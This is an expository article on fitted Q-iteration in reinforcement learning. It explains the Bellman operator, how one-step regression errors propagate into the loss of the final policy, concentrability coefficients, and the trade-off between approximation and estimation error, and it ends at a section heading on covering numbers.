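# Approximation error in fitted Q-iteration and how it depends on the function class

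## Fitted Q-iteration and the Bellman operator

Fitted Q-iteration is an algorithm for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with making a sequence of decisions to collect as much reward as possible. It takes a batch of recorded experience (situations, the actions taken in them, the rewards that followed and the situations that came next) and produces a rule for acting. To do this, it solves a series of ordinary regression problems, each built from the solution of the one before. Any of these regressions can miss its target, either because there is too little data or because the chosen family of functions, such as linear functions of some features or neural networks of a given size, has no member that matches the target. The error from the second cause is called approximation error, and no amount of extra data removes it.

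### Decision processes and Q-functions

The standard model of the problem is a discounted Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability distribution P(· | s, a) over the next state s' when a controller takes action a in state s, a distribution of rewards for each state and action, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the distribution of the next state depends only on the current state and action. In a warehouse, for instance, the state could be the stock on hand, the action the size of today's order, and the reward today's profit. Tomorrow's stock would then depend partly on random demand.

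A policy π assigns to each state an action or a probability distribution over actions. The goal is to find a policy with a large expected value of r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + …, where r_t is the reward at step t. If no reward exceeds R_max in absolute value, this sum is at most V_max = R_max(1 + γ + γ² + …) = R_max/(1-γ). When γ = 0.99, V_max is 100 times R_max.

The Q-function of a policy, Q^π(s, a), is the expected discounted sum of rewards when the controller starts in s, takes action a, and follows π from then on. The optimal Q-function, Q*(s, a), is the largest such value over all policies. Any Q-function also defines a greedy policy, which picks the action with the highest Q-value in every state, and the greedy policy for Q* is optimal. Gordon (1995), in *Stable Fitted Reinforcement Learning*, therefore treats finding the Q-function as solving the whole problem, since the controller can then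 choose an action by comparing Q-values, without knowing P. (Gordon minimises costs instead of maximising rewards, which changes only the sign.) The comparison is easy when there are finitely many actions. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Deep Q-Learning*, assume this but allow the states to range over a continuous region.

### The Bellman operator

The Bellman operator T turns one Q-function into another:

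(TQ)(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[ max_{a'} Q(s', a') | s, a ],

where r(s, a) is the expected reward and the expectation runs over the next state s'. In words, the new value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action afterwards, with the old function Q supplying that second value. The optimal Q-function is the one function that T leaves unchanged: TQ* = Q*.

What makes T useful is that it pulls functions together. Write ‖f‖_∞ for the largest absolute value that f takes anywhere, so that ‖f - g‖_∞ is the largest difference between f and g. Then for any two bounded Q-functions,

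‖TQ - TQ'‖_∞ ≤ γ ‖Q - Q'‖_∞.

Suppose Q and Q' never differ by more than d. Their maxima over the next action then differ by at most d, and so do the averages of those maxima over next states. The Bellman operator multiplies these averages by the discount factor γ and adds the same rewards to both, so the results differ by at most γd. This makes the operator a γ-contraction.

Exact value iteration starts from any bounded Q_0 and applies T over and over, setting Q_{k+1} = TQ_k. Its convergence takes two lines:

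‖Q_{k+1} - Q*‖_∞ = ‖TQ_k - TQ*‖_∞ ≤ γ ‖Q_k - Q*‖_∞,

and therefore ‖Q_K - Q*‖_∞ ≤ γ^K ‖Q_0 - Q*‖_∞.

Reducing the initial error to under one per cent takes 44 rounds with γ = 0.9 and 459 with γ = 0.99. If Q_0 is zero everywhere, Q_1 is the expected immediate reward, Q_2 is the best expected return over two steps, and Q_K is the best expected return over K steps.

Exact value iteration requires P and the expected rewards, which the controller usually does not know. It also requires a separate entry for every state-action pair, which is infeasible when the states are continuous or very numerous. Fitted Q-iteration uses regression to avoid both requirements.

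### The algorithm, step by step

Each data point is a transition (s, a, r, s'), which consists of a state, the action taken there, the reward received, and the next state. The pairs (s, a) come from a distribution σ that depends on how the data were collected. The user also picks a function class F, the set of Q-functions that the regression can return.

1. Choose a number of rounds K and a starting function Q_0, for instance zero everywhere.
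2. For each transition, compute the label y = r + γ max_{a'} Q_k(s', a').
3. Let Q_{k+1} be the function f in F with the smallest average of (y - f(s, a))² over the data.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until Q_K is ready.
5. Return the policy that is greedy for Q_K.

Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel (2005), in *Tree-Based Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning*, suggest choosing the number of rounds K using a bound from exact value iteration. Under this bound, the policy that is greedy with respect to the K-th exact function loses at most 2γ^K R_max/(1-γ)² compared with an optimal policy. For γ = 0.9 and R_max = 1, which give V_max = 10, 73 rounds bring that loss below 0.1. The bound covers only the loss from stopping early, and they note that using it to choose K assumes the fitted functions stay close to the exact ones.

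Why should a regression on these labels imitate T? Fix Q_k, and look at all the transitions that could start from one particular pair (s, a). The reward and the next state vary at random, so the label varies too. Its mean is

E[y | s, a] = r(s, a) + γ E[ max_{a'} Q_k(s', a') | s, a ] = (TQ_k)(s, a),

which is the Bellman update of Q_k, exactly. Suppose the reward is 1, γ is 0.9, and the next state is equally likely to be one where the best Q_k value is 0 or one where it is 10. The label is then 1 half the time and 10 the other half. No single label equals the update, which is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, but their average does, and least-squares regression is a method for estimating averages of this sort from noisy examples.

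The Bellman operator for Q takes the maximum inside the expectation, so fitted Q-iteration needs only one observed next state per transition and no simulator. *Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration* (Munos and Szepesvári, 2008) analyses a related algorithm that fits state values, V(s), instead of state-action values. The Bellman operator for V takes the maximum outside the expectation, so that algorithm has to average several simulated next states for every action and then take the largest average. The largest average is biased, and the bias slows the rate at which the paper's error bound falls with more samples.

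The identity for the mean holds for a given Q_k and a fresh transition. Fan and colleagues meet this condition by drawing a new batch in every round. Ernst and colleagues use the same batch throughout, as do Chen and Jiang (2019) in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*. Q_k then depends on the same transitions that supply the next labels, and the proofs have to allow for this dependence. Reusing samples seems to do little harm in practice. Munos and Szepesvári found no serious loss from it in their related algorithm, and found that it improved sample efficiency when γ was close to 1.

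A larger difference from ordinary regression is that the target changes each round. Someone fitting house prices approximates one unknown function and can choose a function class to suit it. In fitted Q-iteration, the target in round k is TQ_k, so K rounds have K targets, each of which depends on the previous estimate, including its errors. The inputs (s, a) can stay the same while every label changes. Ernst and colleagues describe the functions to be modeled as "a priori totally unpredictable in shape", and give this as a reason to use flexible methods such as trees. They also point out that the successive regressions are independent, so a user may change the complexity of the fitted model between rounds.

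### What least squares controls

With unlimited data, step 3 minimises the expected squared gap between label and prediction, and this splits neatly in two:

E[(y - f(s, a))²] = ‖f - TQ_k‖_σ² + E[ Var(y | s, a) ].

The second term is the noise in the labels. It does not depend on f, so the fit cannot alter it. The first term contains the weighted L2 norm,

‖g‖_σ = ( E_{(s,a)~σ}[ g(s, a)² ] )^{1/2},

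a root-mean-square size in which each state and action counts in proportion to how often it turns up in the data. So with unlimited data the regression returns the member of F nearest to TQ_k in this norm. If TQ_k lies in F, the round reproduces a step of value iteration wherever σ puts weight. If it does not, a gap remains.

The convergence proof for value iteration used the largest-difference norm, but ‖g‖_∞ can be large even when ‖g‖_σ is small. Suppose a million state-action pairs are equally common in the data, and a fitted function is exact everywhere except at one pair, where it is off by 10. Its weighted L2 error is 0.01 and its largest error is 10. *Performance Bounds in Lp norm for Approximate Value Iteration* (Munos, 2007) gives the general relation for N equally weighted points, where the largest difference can be up to √N times the L2 norm. That factor is a thousand in this example,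 which makes the inequality close to useless. In a continuous state space not even that inequality holds, since a function can be badly wrong on a region to which σ gives almost no weight.

The contraction argument does not carry over to the weighted norm, because T can increase the distance between two functions in that norm. Suppose every action in every state leads to one state x, and x accounts for one per cent of the data. Let two Q-functions differ by 1 at x, for all actions, and agree everywhere else. Their σ-distance is √0.01 = 0.1. After one application of T with γ = 0.9, they differ by 0.9 everywhere, so their σ-distance is 0.9, nine times what it was. The example is artificial, but in general an error at a state that is rare in the data can have a large effect after T is applied if actions often lead to that state.

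Munos mentions that some regression methods minimise the largest error, but the common ones (least squares, neural networks, kernel regression) minimise an average loss, and it is hard to get a uniform guarantee over a large state space from any of them. Munos therefore changes the analysis rather than the regression, and bounds the loss of the final policy by weighted norms of the errors in each round. This bound depends on a concentrability coefficient, which limits how much more often any policy can visit a state-action pair than that pair appears in the data.

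### Origins, and the link to deep Q-networks

The idea of alternating Bellman updates with function fitting predates the name "fitted Q iteration". In *Stable Function Approximation in Dynamic Programming*, Gordon (1995) analysed whether the fitting step in fitted value iteration expands or contracts distances, and proved convergence for a class of methods that includes k-nearest-neighbour averaging. Dirk Ormoneit and Śaunak Sen extended the approach to kernel regression in 2002. Ernst and colleagues then allowed any regression method and gave the algorithm its name.

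That generality means that convergence is not guaranteed. Ernst and colleagues showed that the sequence of functions converges when each fit is a weighted average of the labels, with normalised weights that do not depend on the labels and stay the same in every round. With other regression methods, the sequence may never converge. In their experiments, however, a kind of tree ensemble without strict convergence consistently outperformed the kind that had it, so convergence of the sequence is a poor indicator of policy quality.

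In the same year, Riedmiller (2005) used a small neural network as the function class in *Neural Fitted Q Iteration*. On a simulated pole-balancing task, training on 200 episodes of random actions (about 1,200 transitions) produced a fully successful controller in all 50 repetitions.

The deep Q-network is closely related to fitted Q-iteration. It stores transitions in a replay memory, samples small batches from it, and adjusts a neural network by gradient steps towards labels of the same form, r + γ max_{a'} Q(s', a'). The Q in the label is a target network, a copy of the main network that stays frozen for a fixed number of steps before the algorithm refreshes it. While the copy is frozen, the main network is trained on a single regression problem, whose target is T applied to the copy. Each refresh starts a new round. Chen and Jiang therefore view a deep Q-network with a slowly updated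 target network, run on previously collected data, as a stochastic version of fitted Q-iteration.

Fan and colleagues also show what the freezing is for. If the same function f appears in both the label and the prediction, the expected loss becomes

‖f - Tf‖_σ² + γ² E[ Var( max_{a'} f(s', a') | s, a ) ],

taking rewards as deterministic for simplicity. The variance term now depends on f. Minimising the loss therefore favours functions that take similar values at all the states that might come next, whether or not Q* does. With a frozen copy in the label, the variance is a constant again.

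The correspondence is imperfect because Fan and colleagues replace the replay memory with independent draws from a fixed σ and assume that training finds the best network in the class. A working deep Q-network takes a limited number of gradient steps on data that shift as its policy changes. Still, Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, a survey of learning from previously collected data, treat the fitted-Q scheme as the prototype of many methods popular in practice.

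Jiang and Xie warn that in reinforcement learning it is often not enough for F to contain the target function Q*, which would be the natural requirement in ordinary regression. Munos and Szepesvári recall examples with finitely many states, exact Bellman updates and a linear class containing the optimal value function, in which the fitted iterates still diverge. This can happen because the regression in round k has to approximate TQ_k, which may be far from every function in F even when F contains Q*.

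## How one-step errors add up to the loss of the final policy

Each round of fitted Q-iteration adds a new regression error to the error carried over from the previous round. Discounting shrinks the carried-over error, so the total stays bounded. But the bound on the final policy's loss multiplies the error of a single regression by a factor of order 1/(1-γ)², which can be very large.

### The bound for the largest error

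Suppose that ‖Q_k - TQ_{k-1}‖_∞ ≤ ε in every round. This one-step error depends on the function class, the data and the quality of the fit, but for now ε is just a given number. Write e_k = ‖Q_k - Q*‖_∞ for the distance from the optimal Q-function. Since TQ* = Q*, the triangle inequality and the contraction property give

e_k ≤ ‖Q_k - TQ_{k-1}‖_∞ + ‖TQ_{k-1} - TQ*‖_∞ ≤ ε + γ e_{k-1}.

Each round multiplies the old error by γ and adds at most ε. After K rounds,

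e_K ≤ γ^K e_0 + ε(1 + γ + … + γ^{K-1}) ≤ γ^K e_0 + ε/(1-γ).

That bounds the error of the last Q-function, but the algorithm returns a policy. Let π be the greedy policy for Q_K, and let T^π be the Bellman operator for a controller that always follows π:

(T^πQ)(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[ Q(s', π(s')) | s, a ].

This operator is also a γ-contraction, and it leaves Q^π unchanged. Because π picks the action with the highest Q_K value, T^πQ_K = TQ_K. Hence

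Q* - Q^π = (TQ* - TQ_K) + (T^πQ_K - T^πQ^π).

The first bracket is at most γe_K in size. The second is at most γ‖Q_K - Q^π‖_∞, which is at most γ(e_K + ‖Q* - Q^π‖_∞). Collecting the loss on the left gives

‖Q* - Q^π‖_∞ ≤ 2γ/(1-γ) · e_K.

Munos gives the same short argument for state values. The factor 2 arises because Q_K may overestimate the value of the action that π picks and underestimate that of the best action by the same amount. The policy can repeat this error at every step, which gives the factor 1/(1-γ).

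Now let rewards lie between -R_max and R_max, and let Q_0 stay between -V_max and V_max. Then Q_0 and Q* differ by at most 2V_max = 2R_max/(1-γ), and the two steps combine into

‖Q* - Q^π‖_∞ ≤ 2γε/(1-γ)² + 4γ^{K+1}R_max/(1-γ)².

The second term is the algorithmic error. It is the cost of stopping after K rounds, and it would be there even if every regression were perfect. The first term comes from the regressions, and extra rounds do not reduce it. (Starting from Q_0 = 0 turns the 4 into a 2. The result then matches the bound that Ernst and colleagues use to choose K, except for one factor of γ. Their bound is for state values, so it also counts the loss from the first action, which Q* - Q^π holds fixed.)

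The multiplier of ε is 180 when γ = 0.9 and 19,800 when γ = 0.99. With R_max = 1 and ε = 0.01, the regression part of the bound is 1.8 for γ = 0.9, where V_max is 10. For γ = 0.99 it is 198, which is nearly uninformative because no policy can lose more than 2V_max = 200. In general, the bound is informative only if ε is below (1-γ)R_max/γ. When γ = 0.99, this threshold is about one per cent of R_max, or one ten-thousandth of V_max.

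The algorithmic part is much easier to control. With R_max = 1, it falls below 0.01 at K = 100 for γ = 0.9 and at K = 1,512 for γ = 0.99. Running that many rounds helps little if the regressions are poor. The two parts are equal when γ^K = ε/(2R_max), which is after about 50 rounds for γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01. After that, most of the bound comes from the regressions.

### From the largest error to the average error

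Least squares controls only the σ-weighted error. T is not a contraction in that norm, so the recursion above fails, and the proof needs another way to bound how errors propagate from one iteration to the next.

Munos and Szepesvári replace T, which is non-linear because of the maximum, by linear operators. For a policy π, define

(P^πQ)(s, a) = E[ Q(s', π(s')) | s, a ],

the expected value of Q one step later if the controller follows π. Then T^πQ = r + γP^πQ. Let π* be an optimal policy and π_k the greedy policy for Q_k. Since T takes the best action, TQ ≥ T^πQ at every state-action pair and for every policy π, with equality when π is greedy for Q.

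Let ε_k = TQ_{k-1} - Q_k now denote the signed error of round k, a function of the state and action. Comparing T with T^{π*} gives an upper bound, and comparing it with T^{π_{k-1}} gives a lower one:

γP^{π_{k-1}}(Q* - Q_{k-1}) + ε_k ≤ Q* - Q_k ≤ γP^{π*}(Q* - Q_{k-1}) + ε_k.

These inequalities hold pair by pair, with no norm involved. Both sides are linear in the old error, so one can apply them repeatedly from round 1 to round K. A similar comparison handles the greedy step:

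Q* - Q^{π_K} ≤ γ(I - γP^{π_K})^{-1}(P^{π*} - P^{π_K})(Q* - Q_K),

where I is the identity and the inverse stands for the sum I + γP^{π_K} + γ²(P^{π_K})² + …. Putting these together, and taking absolute values, bounds the contribution of round k to the loss by

(I - γP^{π_K})^{-1} γ^{K-k+1} [ (P^{π*})^{K-k+1} + P^{π_K}P^{π_{K-1}}⋯P^{π_k} ] |ε_k|.

The formula can be read as describing an agent that starts from some state and action, follows the final policy for j steps, and then follows either the optimal policy or the sequence π_K, π_{K-1}, …, π_k for K-k+1 more. The bound includes the size of ε_k at the state-action pair where the agent ends up, averaged over the random transitions and discounted by the total number of steps. An error therefore matters to the extent that some policy can reach the pair where it occurs.

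This also explains the squared horizon factor. A journey of m steps can be split between its two stages in at most m ways, each with discount γ^m. There are two kinds of second stage, so the total is at most 2(γ + 2γ² + 3γ³ + …) = 2γ/(1-γ)². If every |ε_k| is at most ε everywhere, this gives the first term of the earlier bound.

### Concentrability

It remains to compare the places where these journeys end with the places where the data lie. Let ρ be the distribution of state-action pairs on which someone will judge the policy. If a journey from ρ ends at pairs with distribution ν, and no pair is more than c times as likely under ν as under σ, then the average of |ε_k| under ν is at most c times its average under σ. Munos and Szepesvári define c(m) as the smallest such c that works for every sequence of m policies. Their concentrability coefficient is

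C = (1-γ)² Σ_{m≥1} m γ^{m-1} c(m).

The weights (1-γ)² m γ^{m-1} add up to 1, so C is a weighted average of the c(m). The average number of steps m under these weights is (1+γ)/(1-γ), which is 19 for γ = 0.9 and 199 for γ = 0.99. C can be finite even if c(m) grows with m, as long as c(m) grows more slowly than (1/γ)^m.

A simpler and stricter condition bounds the ratio after a single transition from any state and action. Its constant is smaller when the dynamics are noisier, and in continuous spaces the condition excludes deterministic transitions. Munos gives the example of a walk along a chain of N states with deterministic moves, where the single-transition constant equals N but a discounted coefficient can be small and independent of N.

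With C in hand, Munos and Szepesvári prove that, given enough samples and rounds, fitted value iteration satisfies with high probability

‖V* - V^{π_K}‖_{p,ρ} ≤ 2γ/(1-γ)² · C^{1/p} · d(TF, F) + a small remainder.

Here ‖g‖_{p,ρ} is the p-th root of the average of |g|^p under ρ, and d(TF, F) is the inherent Bellman error, the largest distance from any function in TF to its best approximation in F. As p grows, C^{1/p} tends to 1, and the bound approaches the one based on the largest error.

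Fan and colleagues have a version for Q-functions, their Theorem 6.1. Let ε_max be the largest of the weighted errors ‖TQ_{k-1} - Q_k‖_σ over the K rounds. Then

E_ρ|Q* - Q^{π_K}| ≤ 2φγ/(1-γ)² · ε_max + 4γ^{K+1}R_max/(1-γ)².

The bound has the same form as before, with ε_max in place of ε and an extra factor φ. The algorithmic term has no φ because the starting error is at most 2V_max everywhere, whatever the data distribution. The theorem assumes nothing about F, so it applies to whatever functions the regressions return.

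The coefficient φ bounds the same weighted average as C, but with κ(m) in place of c(m), where κ(m) is the largest root-mean-square ratio between ν and σ instead of the largest ratio at any single pair. This follows from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

E_ν|ε_k| = E_σ[ (ν/σ) |ε_k| ] ≤ ( E_σ[(ν/σ)²] )^{1/2} ‖ε_k‖_σ.

Using the root-mean-square ratio instead of the largest ratio matters when σ badly under-represents a small region. Suppose a region has probability 0.001 under the data and 0.1 under some policy, and the two distributions are proportional elsewhere. The largest ratio of the policy's probability to the data's is 100, whose square root (the factor for p = 2) is 10. The root-mean-square ratio is about 3.3. *Error Propagation for Approximate Policy and Value Iteration* (Farahmand, Szepesvári and Munos, 2010) had shown that the loss depends on an expected squared ratio of this kind,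 not on the largest ratio.

In the worst case the two measures agree. In the earlier example, every action leads to a state x that supplies one per cent of the data. If x offers only one action, then c(m) = 100 and κ(m) = √(0.01 × 100²) = 10 for every m, because every trajectory ends at x. Multiplying κ by γ = 0.9 gives 9, the factor by which T expanded the weighted distance in that example. The multiplier of ε_max rises from 180 to 1,800.

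The names of these terms vary between papers. Fan and colleagues call the γ^{K+1} term the "algorithmic error" and the whole regression part the "statistical error", although that part includes the bias of a network too small to fit its target. *On the Global Convergence of Fitted Q-Iteration with Two-layer Neural Network Parametrization* (Gaur, Agarwal and Aggarwal, 2022) swaps the labels, using "algorithmic error" for the sum over regressions and "statistical error" for the γ^{K+1} term, which has a 2 instead of a 4 because rewards in that paper lie between 0 and R_max. Munos uses "approximation error" for the entire one-step error, including any part that more data would remove. When comparing results, it is safer to check which term has K in an exponent than to rely on the names.

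### Why some limit on the mismatch is needed

A condition like concentrability is needed for any algorithm, not just for this proof. No algorithm can learn about states missing from its data. Chen and Jiang also show in their Theorem 4 that, without some restriction on the dynamics, there are problems that no algorithm can solve with a reasonable number of samples, even from the most favourable data distribution.

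The construction is a tree of depth H, the integer part of 1/(1-γ), in which each of a state's |A| actions leads to a different child. Only the leaves give rewards. Each leaf gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, except one good leaf, where the probability is slightly higher, at 1/2 + α. Moving the good leaf produces a family of |A|^H problems with identical transitions. To do well, a learner has to find the good leaf, which is the same as finding the best of |A|^H slot machines. This takes a number of samples proportional to |A|^H/α², even if the learner can explore freely. Batch algorithms cannot do better, because the transitions are known and deterministic, so a learner that explores freely could imitate any batch algorithm on any data distribution.

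With two actions and γ = 0.99, the tree has 1/(1-γ) = 100 levels and about 10^30 leaves. The leaves still matter after discounting, because γ^100 is about 0.37.

The difficulty in this example comes from the concentrability coefficient, which is exponentially large. For each leaf there is a policy that reaches it with certainty, but any data distribution has to spread its weight over all the leaves, so at some leaf the ratio of the policy's probability to the data's is at least 10^30. The function class also does not cause the difficulty. Chen and Jiang let F consist of the optimal Q-functions of all the problems in the family, and add a second class that contains every Bellman update of every member of F. The logarithm of the size of F, the usual measure of how much data a finite class requires, is only about 69.

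The theorem shows that some restriction of this kind is necessary, but not whether C or φ is the best way to express it. Chen and Jiang use a simpler coefficient, the largest ratio between a state-action pair's probability under any policy run from the initial states and its probability under the data distribution. Under closure, their guarantee for fitted Q-iteration requires a number of transitions proportional to this coefficient. Even when the data are uniform over all state-action pairs, the coefficient can be as large as the number of pairs.

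The coefficient can be smaller when a few hidden states produce many different observations. In a grid world where the controller sees images, for example, the number of possible images may be enormous while the number of underlying positions is small. Chen and Jiang prove that for such problems, some data distribution always achieves a coefficient equal to the number of hidden states times the number of actions. It is a mixture of distributions that policies generate, so one could collect such data in principle.

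### Later rounds count for more

The bounds with ε or ε_max treat every round as if it were the worst one. Keeping the errors separate in the first recursion, with ε_k = ‖TQ_{k-1} - Q_k‖_∞, gives a finer result. Apart from the algorithmic term, the loss is at most

2γ/(1-γ) · ( ε_K + γε_{K-1} + γ²ε_{K-2} + … + γ^{K-1}ε_1 ).

For γ = 0.9, an error made 22 rounds before the end has less than a tenth the weight of one in the last round. For γ = 0.99, the weight takes 230 rounds to fall that far. Farahmand and colleagues found the same exponential decay for the weighted norms.

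It therefore makes sense to put more effort into the last rounds. For a related family of algorithms, which alternate between evaluating a policy and improving it, *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) concludes that limited samples or computing time are better used to get good estimates in the later iterations. In fitted Q-iteration, the function class may also change between rounds, so one could use the richest class at the end.

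However, the weights describe how an error decays once it has occurred, with the errors of later rounds held fixed. A bad fit in round 3 also changes the targets of rounds 4, 5 and so on, possibly into functions that F approximates poorly. This effect enters the formula only indirectly, through larger values of ε_4 and ε_5. A crude class in the early rounds is therefore more harmful than the weights alone suggest.

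### Is the squared horizon factor tight?

One factor of 1/(1-γ) comes from adding up errors over rounds and the other from following the greedy policy forever. Scherrer and Lesner, in *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, argue that the guarantee 2γε/(1-γ)² is tight for policies that use the same rule at every step, so a better proof cannot remove either factor in general. They also show that policies whose rule changes over time can achieve 2γε/(1-γ). With γ = 0.99, this reduces the multiplier on ε from 19,800 to 198.

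To see where the saving comes from, consider what Q_K actually estimates. It approximates TQ_{K-1}, which is the value of taking an action and then using the greedy policy for Q_{K-1}, with Q_{K-1} supplying the value of what follows. Unrolling this, Q_K estimates the return from following π_{K-1}, then π_{K-2}, and so on back to π_0. Call the true value of this plan U_K. Since U_K = T^{π_{K-1}}U_{K-1} and TQ_{K-1} = T^{π_{K-1}}Q_{K-1},

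‖Q_K - U_K‖_∞ ≤ ε + γ‖Q_{K-1} - U_{K-1}‖_∞.

The original recursion applies again, so Q_K is within ε/(1-γ) of both U_K and Q*, up to terms that vanish as K grows. A controller that follows π_K first, then π_{K-1}, and so on, therefore loses at most γ times the sum of these two distances, which is 2γε/(1-γ). Repeating π_K forever departs from the plan whose value Q_K approximates, which adds the second factor of 1/(1-γ) to the bound.

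The full plan requires the controller to store every Q-function. *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Markov Decision Processes* covers the cases in between, where the controller uses only the last m policies. This multiplies the standard bound by (1-γ)/(1-γ^m). With γ = 0.99, the multiplier of ε falls to about 2,070 for ten policies and about 312 for a hundred.

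The squared factor can also disappear without any change of policy, if the sequence of functions settles down. Munos recalls a bound in which the loss is at most 2/(1-γ) times the distance between a value function and its own Bellman update. In fitted Q-iteration,

‖TQ_K - Q_K‖_∞ ≤ ε + γ‖Q_K - Q_{K-1}‖_∞,

so if the last two functions nearly coincide, the loss is at most about 2ε/(1-γ). Problems that attain the squared factor must therefore be ones where the functions keep moving from round to round. Guaranteed convergence is still no reason to prefer a method, since larger one-step errors can cancel the gain. That may be why the tree ensembles without it did better for Ernst and colleagues.

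### When there is no discount factor

All of these bounds grow without limit as γ approaches 1. Many applications do not discount rewards and aim to maximize the average reward per step. With γ = 1, the basic recursion becomes e_k ≤ e_{k-1} + ε, so old errors never shrink. The functions also grow without limit, since each round adds another reward. Even exact value iteration can fail to produce policies that approach the optimum.

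Lee and Ryu (2025), in *Finite-Time Bounds for Average-Reward Fitted Q-Iteration*, replace the missing contraction with what they call an anchor. After each regression, the algorithm pulls the result back towards the starting function:

Q_k = (1-λ_k) Q_0 + λ_k (fitted version of TQ_{k-1}), with λ_k = k/(k+2).

If Q_0 = 0, this multiplies the fitted function by 1/3 in the first round, 1/2 in the second, and factors ever closer to 1 after that, which is a form of weight decay. The function class also has to change. Lee and Ryu let its range grow in proportion to k, whereas a fixed range of V_max is enough in the discounted case. They also assume that the best achievable average reward is the same from every starting state.

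Let D be the weighted distance from Q_0 to a solution of the average-reward Bellman equation, and ε the largest weighted one-step error. Up to a concentrability factor, the loss in average reward is then at most

8D/(K+2) + (2K/3) ε.

The first term corresponds to the algorithmic error, but it falls like 1/K instead of geometrically. The second term grows with every round. If the one-step error stays the same, extra rounds eventually make this bound worse, whereas they never worsen the discounted bound. To make the total fall like 1/K, Lee and Ryu need the one-step errors to fall like 1/K².

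This makes the bound more sensitive to the function class. If a class leaves an error ε that extra data cannot remove, the best choice of K is about √(12D/ε), and the two terms then add up to roughly 4.6√(Dε). Halving ε reduces this sum by only 29 per cent, but would halve the regression part of the discounted bound.

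## The error of a single regression step

The recursions for the final loss take the one-step error as given. To bound it, suppose a round starts from a fixed function Q, and let Q̂ be the function in F fitted by least squares to n transitions. The one-step error is ‖Q̂ - TQ‖_σ. The function class and the limited data both contribute to this error, and their contributions change differently as F grows.

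### Approximation error and estimation error

Write f* for the member of F nearest to TQ, and a = ‖f* - TQ‖_σ for the approximation error. With n transitions instead of unlimited data, least squares returns Q̂ rather than f*, at a somewhat larger expected loss. The label noise cancels in a comparison of the two losses:

‖Q̂ - TQ‖_σ² = a² + x,

where x is the expected squared loss of Q̂ on a new transition minus that of f*. This x is never negative. It is the estimation error in squared form.

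A small example shows how the parts trade off. Suppose there is one action, the state is uniform between 0 and 1, the exact update TQ rises linearly from 0 to 10, and the labels scatter around it with a standard deviation of 4.5. Let F contain the functions that are constant on each of d equal cells. The best constant in a cell is the value of TQ at the midpoint, which leaves a root-mean-square error of 10/(d√12). Least squares instead uses the average of the roughly n/d labels in each cell, which adds about 4.5²d/n to the mean squared error.

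| Cells | Approximation error | Estimation error, n = 10,000 | One-step error, n = 10,000 | One-step error, n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 200 | 0.014 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.065 |

With 10,000 transitions, about 20 cells is the best choice. With a million, the best choice is about 94 cells, which gives an error of 0.053. The extra data barely reduces the error of the class with five cells.

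The calculation is easy only because the target is known and the fit is a simple average. In general, TQ is unknown and Q̂ depends on the data in a complicated way. One therefore seeks a bound on x that holds for any target and any class of a given size.

### From the sample to the true error

Munos and Szepesvári derive such a bound in their Lemma 1, for the algorithm that fits state values. It draws N states from σ, and at each state it simulates M next states for every action. The label y is the largest of the resulting averages. Let V be the previous function, V' the fitted one, f* the member of F nearest to TV, and ‖g‖_N the root-mean-square size of g over the N sampled states. For a small number e, the proof runs as follows:

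1. ‖V' - TV‖_σ ≤ ‖V' - TV‖_N + e (replace the true norm by the sample norm)
2. ≤ ‖V' - y‖_N + 2e (replace the exact target by the labels)
3. ≤ ‖f* - y‖_N + 2e (V' fits the labels at least as well as f* does)
4. ≤ ‖f* - TV‖_N + 3e (return from the labels to the target)
5. ≤ ‖f* - TV‖_σ + 4e (return to the true norm)

The last norm is the approximation error, so the one-step error exceeds it by at most 4e. Only the third step uses the fact that V' minimises the loss. If the optimiser stops short of the minimum, as it usually does with neural networks, the shortfall enters the bound at this step.

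Step 5 concerns f*, which does not depend on the sample, so the ordinary law of large numbers is enough. Step 1 is harder because V' was chosen to best fit these particular states, and a function chosen for its small error on a sample usually has a larger error elsewhere. Learning theory's standard remedy is to bound the gap between sample norm and true norm for all members of F at once, so that the bound covers whichever function the fit returns. The size of this bound depends on how many essentially different functions F contains.

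The lemma requires very large samples. When V_max = 10 and 4e = 1, a tenth of V_max, N must be at least 18 billion states, even for a class with a single member, and M must be more than 20,000 next states for each state and action. The lemma is useful for understanding how the sample sizes scale with the accuracy, but not for planning an experiment.

Steps 2 and 4 work only if the labels are close to the target, which is why M has to be large. Fitted Q-iteration has only one next state per transition, so its labels can be far from the target however many transitions there are. In the earlier example with a target of 5.5, every label was off by 4.5. The chain would therefore give an error bound that never falls below a constant. A proof for Q-values must instead use the averaging out of noise in the fit.

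### Why state values need extra samples

Fitting state values needs large M whatever the method of proof, because each label is the maximum of several averages, and the maximum of noisy estimates is too high on average. Suppose two actions have the same true value, and estimating each from one simulated outcome gives an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation 1. The larger estimate then exceeds the true value by 0.56 on average. With ten such actions, the excess is 1.54. Averaging M outcomes per action divides these figures by √M, but adding more states doesn't change them, so with M = 1 the regression would converge to a function that is too high even with unlimited states.

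The simulation budget must therefore cover both more states and more outcomes per state. For least squares, Munos and Szepesvári find that the best split of n = N × M has N growing like n^(2/3) and M like n^(1/3). Ignoring constants and the size of the class, a million samples would cover 10,000 states with 100 outcomes each. The estimation error then falls like n^(-1/6), compared with n^(-1/4) for ordinary regression under the same kind of proof. Reducing the error to a tenth therefore requires a million times as much data, rather than ten thousand times as much.

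Labels for Q-values avoid this bias because the maximum comes before any averaging over next states. A second outcome from the same state and action would help less than a transition from a new pair. Munos and Szepesvári expected that switching to action values would remove the inefficiency but require a larger class, since F must then represent one function of the state for each action. In their bound, the measure of class size grows by a factor of |A|, the number of actions.

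Overestimation can still occur in fitted Q-iteration. If Q contains random errors, the maximum tends to select actions whose estimated values are too high, which makes TQ too high as well. This excess is part of the difference between TQ and TQ*, which is already included in the recursion over rounds, and it adds nothing to the distance between Q̂ and TQ.

### Covering numbers and a bound for Q-values

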